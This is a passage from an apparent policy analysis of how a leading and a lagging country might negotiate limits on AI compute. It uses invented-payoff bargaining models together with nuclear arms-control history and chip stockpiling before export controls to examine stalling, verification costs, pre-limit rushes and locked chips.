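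Reliable verification should have a similar effect, because it makes an agreement more likely to last. Suppose each side gains five points a year more from its own preferred deal than from the other's, and loses one point for each month without an agreement. If they expect the agreement to collapse after two years, better terms are worth ten points in all, so neither would gain by holding out for more than ten months. If good inspections would make the agreement last ten years, the same terms are worth 50 points, and holding out could be worthwhile for up to 50 months. In a simple version of this contest, the standoff lasts half the maximum on average, or five months in the first case and 25 in the second.

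Reliable verification also makes an agreement more valuable while it lasts, so the two sides lose more in each month without one. If that monthly loss doubled to two points, the average standoff would fall from 25 months to about a year, still longer than the five months they would spend arguing over a deal that neither expected to last.

The governments could lower the stakes by signing for two years at a time. This would help less if both expected the first terms to become the starting point for every renewal. The laggard would probably find a long standoff easier to bear if the gap were closing, because its alternative to a deal would improve each month.

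### What inspections expose

A government may like the terms of a deal but still refuse to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control, because the openness that proves compliance can also threaten a state's security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* adds that monitoring can reveal a state's other capabilities or targets for an attack.

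The problem is worse for technology with both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma for states that want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification for superintelligence because they expect a project to build it to look very different from civilian AI and to stay separate from the rest of the economy. Verification has worked under those conditions in the past. Their expectation seems doubtful for the AI companies of 2026, which develop new models on much the same chips that serve their customers. An inspector who checked those chips for forbidden training could also see much else.

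The leader has more technical secrets to lose. Petrie and colleagues warn that the openness that current methods require could speed up the transfer of technology between rivals, which can narrow the gap even under a freeze. Theft of a finished model would be worse, and Aarne and Petrie think a thief might need to break into only one device to extract the model.

The laggard has more to fear from a count of its chips than the leader does. It has fewer data centres, so each one is a more valuable target. If it obtained some of its chips by smuggling or by renting them through other companies, an honest declaration would show the leader which routes to close. Outsiders also know less about Chinese chips than about most others. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but could attribute another 1.12 million only to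 China.

Inspections could also expose the bluff described earlier, in which a laggard only pretends to be catching up. If inspectors counted its chips before the two sides settled the terms, the leader would learn that it was not catching up, so a bluffing laggard would want to agree on the split before it admitted any inspectors. A laggard that really was catching up might welcome an early count, since it would support its claim to a larger share.

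Inspections that expose secrets can cancel the pressure to sign that ready verification tools create. Suppose the laggard would lose ten points by openly refusing, so that waiting would be worth 32 and signing 35. It would then prefer to sign. If inspections exposed secrets worth another four points, signing would be worth only 31, and the laggard would refuse. Checks that revealed fewer secrets would lead it to sign, even if they were no better at catching cheats.

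### The cost of deterring a cheat

Inspectors also cost money, and an agreement can need more inspection than either side is willing to pay for. Gan works out when this happens, using a game in which the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the laggard accepts or refuses. If they agree, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to keep the pause or secretly resume development.

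In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances while its rival keeps the pause gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ (1 − q) · 3.2 + q · 1.0

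which requires *q* to be at least 32%. This is surprisingly low, because a country that cheats risks losing 1.5 to gain only 0.7.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the time available. If inspectors make *m* findings a month on average, and the victim has *w* months to respond before the cheat overtakes it, then

q = 1 − e^(−mw)

Reaching 32% requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. With 12 months to respond, that means at least 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. With six months, the required rate doubles.

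Each country gains 1.5 from the pause, so it will accept monitoring costs of at most 1.5. In Gan's example, monitoring costs 27 times *m*, so *m* can be at most 0.056. That is just enough to deter cheating if the victim has 6.9 months to respond. If the victim has less time, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

Even if both sides comply, the time needed to catch up secretly shrinks during the pause, because both keep installing chips that a later cheat could use. In the example, the laggard would need 12 months if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The pause can therefore be sustained until month 18.9. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a warning, the limit would fall to month 10.9.

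At half the monitoring cost, a pause can be supported to month 31.8. Cooperation doesn't fail at that point, but the game no longer applies, because Gan's pause lasts 36 months and the leader would restart on schedule before a later cheat could overtake it. At double the cost, neither side would agree to a pause.

A stronger laggard needs closer watching. The cases below include the stronger laggards mentioned earlier, which are also six months behind but copy less.

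| Speed of the laggard's own research, compared with the leader's | Months needed to catch up at the start | Monitoring needed, compared with the main example | Last month a pause can be supported |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13% (main example) | 12.0 | 1 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 100%, with equal computing power | 4.4 | 2.7 | never |

Halving the monitoring cost would make a pause possible even in the last case, though by Gan's formula it would hold for only about five months.

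These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. His test is also modest, since a cheat would still succeed 68% of the time under the minimum monitoring. A government that insisted on catching nine cheats out of ten would need six times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for. The cost also includes only resources, not the secrets that inspections expose. If those secrets were worth as much as the inspections cost, the total would double and the pause could never begin.

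Cheaper verification may also encourage stalling. This is an inference from Gan's results, since his game doesn't cover a laggard that delays signing to catch up. When monitoring is expensive, such a laggard risks losing the deal, because once it is close to the leader, a deal may need more monitoring than the two sides can afford. Cheap monitoring makes a late deal possible, so the laggard has less to lose by waiting.

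In the 65 to 35 example, suppose again that losing the chance of a deal would cut each side's result by 40%. If monitoring is expensive and the laggard sees a 50% chance that a deal will be impossible next year, waiting is worth 33 to it, so it signs today for 35. If cheap monitoring lowers that chance to 10%, waiting is worth 40, so the laggard stalls. By paying for better tools, the leader makes a later deal more likely to remain possible, which gives the laggard a reason to wait.

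### Inspectors or locked chips

Verification can reveal cheating, but it deters cheating only if the other side would respond. Gan's main example assumes that it would. He also considers the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race at full speed would probably end in catastrophe. With risks that high, the leader at the start of the pause would rather let a cheating laggard get ahead than join the race. The laggard would know this, so monitoring would not deter it. The leader's threat to restart would become believable only after six months of safety research.

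Locked chips would avoid this problem because they would not run prohibited work. Aarne and Petrie compare them with a deal that relies on verification alone, which would leave both countries with large numbers of unrestricted chips. If that deal broke down, they could turn all of those chips to the prohibited work at once, and the race that followed might be faster and more dangerous than the one they had stopped.

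Even so, Aarne and Petrie think that verification alone would probably be the more stable arrangement. In their model, a country keeps the agreement if

V · (1 − P) · W < 1

Here *V* is the value of winning the race divided by the value of the agreement, *P* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *W* is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. If *V* is 1.5 and *P* is 10%, cheating is better than keeping the agreement only if *W* is above 74%.

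When inspectors catch a violation quickly and the other side can respond at once, the first side to cheat has only slightly more than a 50% chance of winning. Locked chips slow that response. If one country secretly found a way to unlock its chips, the other country's chips would stay locked while it looked for a way to do the same. With an 80% chance of winning, the first country would find cheating worthwhile.

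The result depends heavily on how much a country values winning. If it values winning twice as much as the agreement, it gains by cheating once *W* passes 56%, and even fast inspections might not keep *W* below that.

The model gives the laggard another reason to wait. In the first case, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would reject an equal agreement, because racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement only 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. In this example, the concessions would need to make the agreement at least 8% more valuable to the leader. If the laggard waited until the leader's chance of winning fell below 74%, it wouldn't have to offer any.

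Locked chips would probably lengthen the talks as well. They would take years to develop and spread, and the gap would keep changing during that time. Their rules would also be hard to escape once in force, so by Fearon's reasoning both sides would bargain harder over each one.

### When each effect matters most

Whether ready verification shortens stalling depends on how much a side would lose by refusing openly, what secrets inspections would expose, and how likely it is that a later deal will be impossible. The table combines these factors for the side that is behind in the 65 to 35 example, assuming that verification is ready and the gap is closing.

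| Price of refusing | Cost of exposure | Chance that a later deal is impossible | Signing now | Waiting | Laggard's choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 35 | 40 | waits |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 35 | 30 | signs |
| 10 | 8 | 10% | 27 | 30 | waits |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 35 | 33 | signs |

Verification tools that are ready to use are most likely to persuade a laggard to sign when other countries care about the outcome and can impose serious consequences for refusing. China, for instance, would have more to lose by refusing a scheme that many of its trading partners had endorsed than one that Washington alone had designed. The tools would also have to reveal little beyond whether a country was complying, or the laggard would have a legitimate reason to refuse them.

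Exposure should matter most if inspectors need access to military computing, or if the side that is behind depends on secrecy to obtain chips. The cost of monitoring becomes decisive when the two sides are nearly equal, since a side that cheated could get ahead within a few months. Harder bargaining is a danger mainly when both sides already want a deal and expect it to last, because governments that see no prospect of agreement have little reason to fight over the details.

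If the gap is growing, the same tools work better on the leader. With a 10% chance that a later deal will be impossible, the leader gets 66 points by waiting and 65 by signing today, so a penalty of just over one point for refusing would be enough to make it sign. The laggard in the first row of the table would hold out until the penalty passed five points. In practice, the leader may be harder to penalize, because the countries that would have to do so also depend on its chips and models.

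## Whether either side will rush before limits take effect

A government that has decided to sign a limit still has time before the limit takes effect. If the terms cap each side at the holdings inspectors count on a *baseline date*, anything a side adds before then may be worth having for years.

### When a rush pays

A side gains from rushing if what it can add and keep is worth more than the extra expense and the danger of wrecking the talks:

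p · V > C + d · D

Here *V* is the value of the additions under the limit, and *p* is the chance that the limit takes effect despite the rush and lets the side keep the additions. *C* is the extra cost of building early, *d* is how much the rush lowers the chance of a deal, and *D* is how much more the deal was worth to that side than racing.

In the first example in this report, a freeze was worth 10 points more to the laggard than racing. Suppose the laggard could rush to add chips worth four points under the freeze, but would lose one point by rushing, and the freeze has an 80% chance of taking effect if nobody rushes. Rushing then leaves the laggard better off unless it lowers that chance by more than 16 percentage points. If the chance were only 30%, a drop of two percentage points would be enough to make rushing a mistake.

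When verification is available, a limit is more likely to take effect, so each month of building beforehand is more valuable, but there are fewer months in which to build. In the table, a side that hurries can add one extra unit of computing power a month, and hurrying has a downside equal to the value of half a unit. The table leaves out the risk that hurrying would wreck the talks.

| Situation | Months to build | Chance the limit takes effect | Net gain per month | Total gain from rushing |
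|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tools not ready | 24 | 20% | −0.3 | none, so no rush |
| Tools ready, limit in four months | 4 | 80% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Tools ready, limit in a year | 12 | 80% | 0.3 | 3.6 |

Having verification tools ready can therefore set off a rush that would not otherwise have happened, and a distant starting date triples the gain from rushing. Governments could easily end up with a distant date, as in the last row, because legislatures want time to ratify and companies want time to adjust.

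The incentive to rush also depends on the terms of the limit. A freeze in place lets each side keep every chip it installs before the baseline date, so both have a reason to hurry. Under a common ceiling, neither side gains much by hurrying, because a side below the ceiling can build later and a side above it has to give up the surplus. Under a fixed ratio, the incentive lasts only until the negotiators agree on the numbers.

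### How much each side could add

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, it grows by 41% in three months and quadruples in a year, even if neither side rushes. The table applies this rate to the earlier example, in which the leader has 100 units and the laggard has 40. The last column shows what happens if the laggard rushes and doubles its stock every five months while the leader still takes six.

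| Months until the limit | Leader | Laggard | Gap in units | Leader's advantage if only the laggard rushes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 141 | 57 | 85 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 159 | 63 | 95 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 6 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 12 | 400 | 160 | 240 | 1.9 to 1 |

Ordinary growth before the limits take effect adds more computing power than rushing does. A freeze that takes effect in a year would hold both sides at four times their present computing power, so a government worried about dangerous AI should care how long the notice period is even if it trusts its rival not to rush.

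Construction time limits how much a side can build once a limit is announced. Finke, citing Epoch AI, reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12 months. If a limit takes effect within four months of its announcement, even a builder that matched the record could barely finish a new site in time. Finke adds that these times could shorten if the smallest data centres that the agreement restricts become easier to build.

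Even a short notice period would give companies time for other additions. They could finish sites already under construction and fill them with chips. If the terms counted chips by ownership, a company could also buy chips and store them in a warehouse. Developers could complete training runs, which matters under a treaty that lets existing models stay in service, as MIRI's draft does.

The leader is better placed to rush in most respects. It has more half-built sites, more chips on order and more companies that can pay for them. If the United States and China each bought 10% more AI chips than planned, Parrack's ratio implies that the United States would gain about nine times as much computing power as China. The leader may also be able to slow the laggard's rush by refusing to sell it chips.

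A leader has more to lose if the talks collapse. In the first example, the leader was 20 points better off with the freeze than with racing, twice the laggard's benefit. For the same four-point gain, the leader should rush only if rushing lowered the chance of a deal by less than nine percentage points. But if the leader could gain twice as much at twice the cost, it would accept the same 16-point drop in that chance as the laggard.

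### The nuclear tests of 1958

A finding that inspectors could verify a limit helped set off a rush in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were about to stop testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union moved first, announcing on 31 March that it would stop and calling on the other two to do the same. It had just finished a long series of tests and the United States was about to begin one in the Pacific, so an immediate halt would have suited the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that the offer came right after Soviet tests "of unprecedented intensity".

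Much of the pressure to rush tests into Operation Hardtack, the American series in the Pacific, came from government agencies, while President Eisenhower wanted a smaller series. The weapons laboratories saw that it might be their last, and they and the military hurried to add tests, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*. In January, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had already complained that the plan was back up to 25 tests, against the president's direction. By August, the series had reached 35.

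Experts from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva that summer to study whether they could detect secret tests. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) of 22 August, Eisenhower welcomed their shared conclusion that supervising a ban was technically possible. He offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when negotiations would begin. A *Draft Presidential Statement*, published by the Office of the Historian, had set the date at 1 October.

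The laboratories did most of their testing in the 30 extra days. On 28 August the Atomic Energy Commission asked for 16 more tests in Nevada. Its chairman went back to the president five more times, and the laboratories eventually carried out 37 tests in fifty days. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* lists them by date, and 29 fell in October, including four on 22 October and four on 30 October. The laboratories would presumably have carried out some of these sooner if the earlier date had stood. A final device hung from a balloon throughout 31 October, until officials cancelled the test at midnight because the shock wave might have damaged Las Vegas.

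Britain held its last four tests in August and September. Wikipedia's *Operation Grapple* (2024) describes them as trials of ways to boost bombs and to protect them against nearby nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September and held two more tests after the deadline, on 1 and 3 November.

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the totals for each year:

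| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 |

The United States and the Soviet Union both more than doubled their nuclear tests in 1958, but the United States, which was ahead, added 45 and the Soviet Union only 18. However, the American laboratories gained less than the number of tests suggests. At least ten of the Nevada tests went into making one small warhead both safe and effective, and several of those produced a much weaker explosion than the designers had predicted.

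The rush did not prevent the moratorium. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (7 November 1958), Eisenhower said that the two late Soviet tests had freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would continue the suspension for the time being. The rush may have made the pause easier to accept. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that the weapons scientists were exhausted and had enough data to occupy them for at least a year or two.

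The rush to test also made a treaty harder to reach. When American scientists analysed the results of the Nevada tests, they concluded that the network of control posts agreed in Geneva would be inadequate. The United States then proposed joint research on detecting underground explosions, but the two sides never agreed on it. It was better to learn before signing that verification was less ready than the experts had thought, but the negotiators lost the technical agreement they had started from and did not conclude a treaty until 1963.

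### France and China before the 1996 treaty

In 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to finish negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. This agreement gave any country that wanted more tests a deadline.

In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would carry out eight nuclear tests, its first in three years. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), a panel of military experts had advised him that French scientists needed more test results before they could modernise the country's weapons with simulations alone. France carried out five tests that year and a sixth on 27 January 1996. Chirac ended the series the next day, two tests early, after protests abroad and a boycott of French goods.

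This rush probably made agreement easier. The French experts wanted the data so that France could do without further tests, which made a permanent ban easier to accept. According to Summers's *The history of test ban treaties*, France endorsed a ban on even the smallest explosions in September 1995, three months after announcing its own series. According to the CTBTO's *Fifteenth anniversary of France's last nuclear test*, Chirac had promised before the tests that France would sign. That promise made the tests less likely to wreck the talks, because other governments could expect France to sign once the series ended. France signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened, and in 1998 it and Britain became the first nuclear powers to ratify it.

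China is a weaker example of a rush. It held two tests in 1995 and two in 1996, but it had also held two in 1994 and two in 1992. It seems to have continued at its usual pace for as long as it could. It promised that its test on 29 July 1996 would be its last, and according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, it then declared a moratorium. It signed the treaty eight weeks later. Its tests did not noticeably delay the treaty, which was ready within the deadline.

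In January 1996, the Los Angeles Times' *Dancing Around a Test Ban* said China might keep testing nuclear weapons until the test ban treaty became legally binding, an unknown period after it was signed. Thirty years later, the treaty has still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it have not. The Arms Control Association lists no Chinese test since July 1996, so China did not use the delay to keep testing. But an AI treaty that left companies free to build until every legislature had ratified it could give them years to do so.

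### Chips bought ahead of export controls

Chinese technology companies have rushed to buy American AI chips before Washington could stop the sales. After the United States tightened export controls in October 2023, the chipmaker Nvidia launched the H20, a weaker chip that it could still legally sell in China, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*. Chinese buyers soon had reason to fear that the next round of controls would cover the H20 too.

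KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that in 2024 the three companies began preparing for limits. They asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a full year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued the orders at more than $12 billion. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that Chinese companies placed at least $16 billion in orders in the first three months of 2025. GuruFocus' *Chinese Tech Giants Place $16B in Nvidia AI Chip Orders* (2025) puts Nvidia's sales in China for the whole previous financial year at $17.1 billion.

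Some of this was ordinary demand. The Standard cites an earlier Reuters report that the popularity of DeepSeek's cheap models was driving orders. But the timing and size of the three companies' request are harder to explain by ordinary demand.

The rush to buy H20s mostly failed. Nvidia had delivered only several billion dollars' worth by April, when the American government began to require licences for the chip. The buyers had the money and the motive, but the American government could block the sales. A treaty that counted orders would have credited the buyers with the full amount, though they had received only a fraction of it.

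No agreement was under negotiation during this rush, so the rush neither prevented nor eased one. The absence of talks may help to explain the rush's size. The buyers had no deal to wreck, so *d* in the formula above was zero and they had only the expense to consider. Companies might behave similarly during real talks, since each would keep the benefit of its own purchases while the whole country bore the risk of losing the deal.

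### Ways to prevent a rush

Negotiators could remove the reward for rushing by basing the limits on the chips each side held before anyone expected a limit. But when computing power is growing quickly, such a baseline would force deep cuts. If both sides' stocks double every six months, a baseline from one year ago would cover only a quarter of their present chips, and they would have to switch off the rest. They could avoid this by using the old date only to set the ratio between their limits and setting the overall level separately.

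A laggard whose stock had grown over the year from 30% to 40% of the leader's would reject the earlier date because it would fix the lower ratio, just as Japan refused to give up the *Mutsu*. Inspectors would also have to establish what each side owned a year ago. Sales records would help with chips that companies bought openly, but a laggard that wanted credit for smuggled chips would have to reveal how it got them. Backdating also can't take away what people have learned. Scientists at the American laboratories would still have known the results of their October tests, and developers who trained a model after the baseline date would keep what they learned from it even if they had to delete it.

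Both sides could also agree to a *standstill*, in which they stop adding to their holdings while they negotiate. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing, for example, moved the rush earlier, to the ten weeks before it began. An AI standstill would do the same unless it started almost immediately, which would require the verification tools to be ready.

A standstill also amounts to a freeze in place. When the gap is closing, it gives the leader what it wants without a concession, so the leader has little reason to finish the talks. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the standstill. When the gap is growing, the laggard has little reason to finish the talks, and the leader may refuse the standstill.

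Even when both sides accept a standstill, they may disagree about what it covers. Eisenhower decided that very small nuclear experiments were not weapons tests, and the Los Alamos laboratory began a series of 35 in early 1960. AI companies could similarly argue that a long series of small training runs did not count as a large one. A country outside the standstill can also go ahead, as France did when it tested its first bomb in February 1960.

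Both sides can prepare to resume during a standstill. During the nuclear test moratorium, the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep its Nevada site ready to resume full tests within 90 days. When the moratorium formally expired at the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was free to test again after giving notice, and that research and laboratory experiments would continue. Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that pressure for testing on both sides eventually ended the moratorium. The Soviet Union unexpectedly broke it in 1961 and carried out 59 tests that year. The United States carried out 96 in 1962, its highest annual total, partly because it again expected a ban, this time on tests in the atmosphere.

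Finke sees a similar danger in an AI agreement with a fixed end date. Developers confident that governments would not renew it could spend its last months preparing to move fast as soon as it expired.

A less ambitious option would be for each government to declare its chip stocks before they discuss the terms. Plan A includes declarations of this kind. A declaration wouldn't stop anyone from building, but any chips that appeared later would stand out, so a rush would be more likely to anger the other side.

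The governments might not declare honestly. Under a freeze in place, a laggard with 40 units could claim 50 and buy the missing ten before the inspectors arrived. It could also declare 30 and hide ten, which would give it a secret reserve for training outside the agreement. A prompt count would expose an inflated declaration more reliably than a hidden reserve, since undeclared chips are hard to find. If both sides expect the declaration to become the baseline, they will also buy more before they declare.

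Finally, a treaty could limit how the two sides use their chips without limiting how many they own. If each side may train models only up to a certain size, extra chips don't raise that limit, so most of the reason to stockpile disappears.

But the chips would keep accumulating. At Gan's rate of growth, each side would have 16 times as many after two years, and under the same assumptions its research could run four times as fast if it used those chips for research. This is why a laggard in Gan's example could catch up so much sooner by cheating late in a pause. A limit on use therefore reduces the rush before the deal but makes a later breakdown more dangerous.

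Advance notice could also set off a rush to train. If companies may keep using models they finish before the limits take effect, each has reason to start its largest possible run as soon as it hears of the talks. With four months' notice, a three-month run could start after the announcement and still finish in time. Negotiators could exempt only runs that began before the announcement, but inspectors would then need trustworthy records of when each run started, and the companies keep those records.

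## What leaders and laggards did in earlier arms negotiations

Most of the predictions so far come from models with invented numbers. They imply that a laggard will resist a freeze while it is catching up, and that when verification is available, the sides will argue less about cheating and more about the terms of a deal. Four nuclear negotiations offer a rough test, because in each one side was ahead and another could still catch up. The methods for verifying a deal ranged from untried to well established.

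### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials disagreed about how long that would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime bomb project, expected a much longer monopoly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that he thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium and the skill to exploit poorer ore quickly. Many policymakers shared his confidence.

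An American expert panel that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer concluded in March 1946 that inspections alone would not be enough to control atomic energy. Nobody had yet tested an inspection system for it. The panel proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the agreement collapsed.

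Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented the official American proposal for controlling atomic weapons in June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a control system was in "effective operation", but he gave no date. He also wanted to remove the great powers' right to veto punishment of violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

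The Baruch and Gromyko plans would both have ended with no country having atomic bombs, but the order of the steps determined who would be exposed in the meantime. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could keep its bombs until the controls were built, so the lack of ready verification favoured the leader. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could confirm that other countries were not building bombs.

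Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show how pressure over verification affected the laggard. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether, a criticism American delegates were also making. In November Stalin agreed to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal. Soviet diplomats no longer seemed to reject inspection, but they still insisted on a ban on atomic weapons. Two years later they were instructed to treat quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban.

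The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted 10-0 on 30 December 1946 to adopt a report based on Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko was expected to oppose the loss of the veto in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block the plan.

The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on atomic bombs during the Baruch Plan talks. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945. The number of atomic bombs in the world, nearly all of them American, rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a recent retelling for the AI debate, describes haggling that lasted until that test ended the chance of a deal. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the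 plan a dead letter by early 1947, with only token debate after that. If so, little negotiation was left by the time the Soviet test ended the American monopoly.

Readily available inspection would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Such a late recollection is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the Truman administration had lost hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. The leader expected to stay ahead for many years and the laggard expected to catch up, so both had reason to wait.

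### The test-ban talks, 1958 to 1963

The United States was still ahead in weapons design when talks on a nuclear test ban began. In the spring of 1958, an American advisory committee concluded that a halt to testing would preserve the country's technical lead for at least several years, and that the lead could not be kept otherwise. The committee wanted an agreement soon after that year's American tests. A leader that expects the gap to close should reason this way. The Soviet Union, though behind, was also calling for a halt.

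This time the two sides began with verification, at the experts' meeting in Geneva in the summer of 1958. Eight countries sent scientists, but *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's CIA account, describes the meeting as in effect one between the Soviet Union and the West. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, the scientists' plan for policing a ban was a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts, about ten of them on ships.

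The scientists also agreed that seismic signals could not always distinguish an earthquake from a nuclear test. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would produce the same signals as an underground test of about five kilotons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Inspectors would have to visit the sites to find out what had happened. The scheme was only partly ready, because experts from both sides had accepted it but it had not yet been built.

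The diplomats took over that October, and the talks soon stalled over who would work at the posts, since a local crew might hide a test and a foreign crew might spy. The N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva* reported that by February 1959 the Soviet delegation had rejected international staffing on the territory of the three nuclear powers. The delegation also said it would have no confidence in international crews in India, Sweden or Mexico, which had no nuclear weapons.

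The dispute later moved to the number of inspections. Time reported that the West asked for at least twelve a year in the Soviet Union, and quoted the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, calling the Soviet attitude an obsession that "locks the door to disarmament". By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections and the United States wanted seven.

To see why a difference of four visits mattered enough to lose a treaty, suppose sensors pick up 40 suspicious events in a country each year and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit.

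| Visits a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten secret tests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 7.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 17.5% | 89% |
| 12 | 30% | 98% |

Even twelve on-site inspections would probably miss a single nuclear test, while three would be more likely than not to expose a series of ten. Real inspectors would do better, because seismologists could tell them which events looked most suspicious. The right number of inspections therefore depended on whether one small test could change the military balance, and the two sides could not settle that by measurement. For the Soviet Union, each extra inspection also gave foreigners another chance to look around the country.

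American officials insisted that the number of inspections had to follow from the science and rejected a quota chosen for political reasons. They had also lost confidence in the 1958 detection network, which they thought would miss small underground tests. So both sides held up the treaty. Even what counted as an inspection remained unsettled. The records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament for March 1963 show an American delegate quoting Rusk's complaint that nobody had satisfactorily answered the question "the number of what?"

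The delay ended in the summer of 1963, when the two sides dropped the part of the ban that needed inspectors, and underground testing continued. The treaty that August prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, all of which other countries could detect from outside the testing country.

Verification tools have improved greatly. A network of about 300 sensor stations now supports the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the network detected all six of North Korea's known tests and that verification takes up roughly $100 million a year of the treaty organisation's budget. Despite this working system, some governments whose ratification is required have still not ratified the treaty.

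### SALT I, 1969 to 1972

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's missile fields from orbit, so they could agree to limit missiles without admitting inspectors. This removed much of the exposure to a rival that makes arms control hard, because the satellites were already overhead with or without an agreement.

The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles for most of the 1960s. President Johnson proposed talks in 1967, but the Soviet government did not agree until mid-1968, as its missile force was catching up with the American one. The United States postponed the talks because Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969.

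The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted two and a half years. In that time the number of Soviet land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles rose from about 1,000 to about 1,500. The United States had stopped at 1,054 in 1967. The two governments signed a five-year Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972, alongside a separate treaty limiting missile defences. These numbers come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

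| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* explains that the agreement froze launchers in place, counting those under construction as well as finished ones. Every silo the Soviet Union began during the talks therefore raised the number it was allowed to keep. A side could go above its starting level for submarines only by dismantling the same number of older launchers, so the totals stayed at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union.

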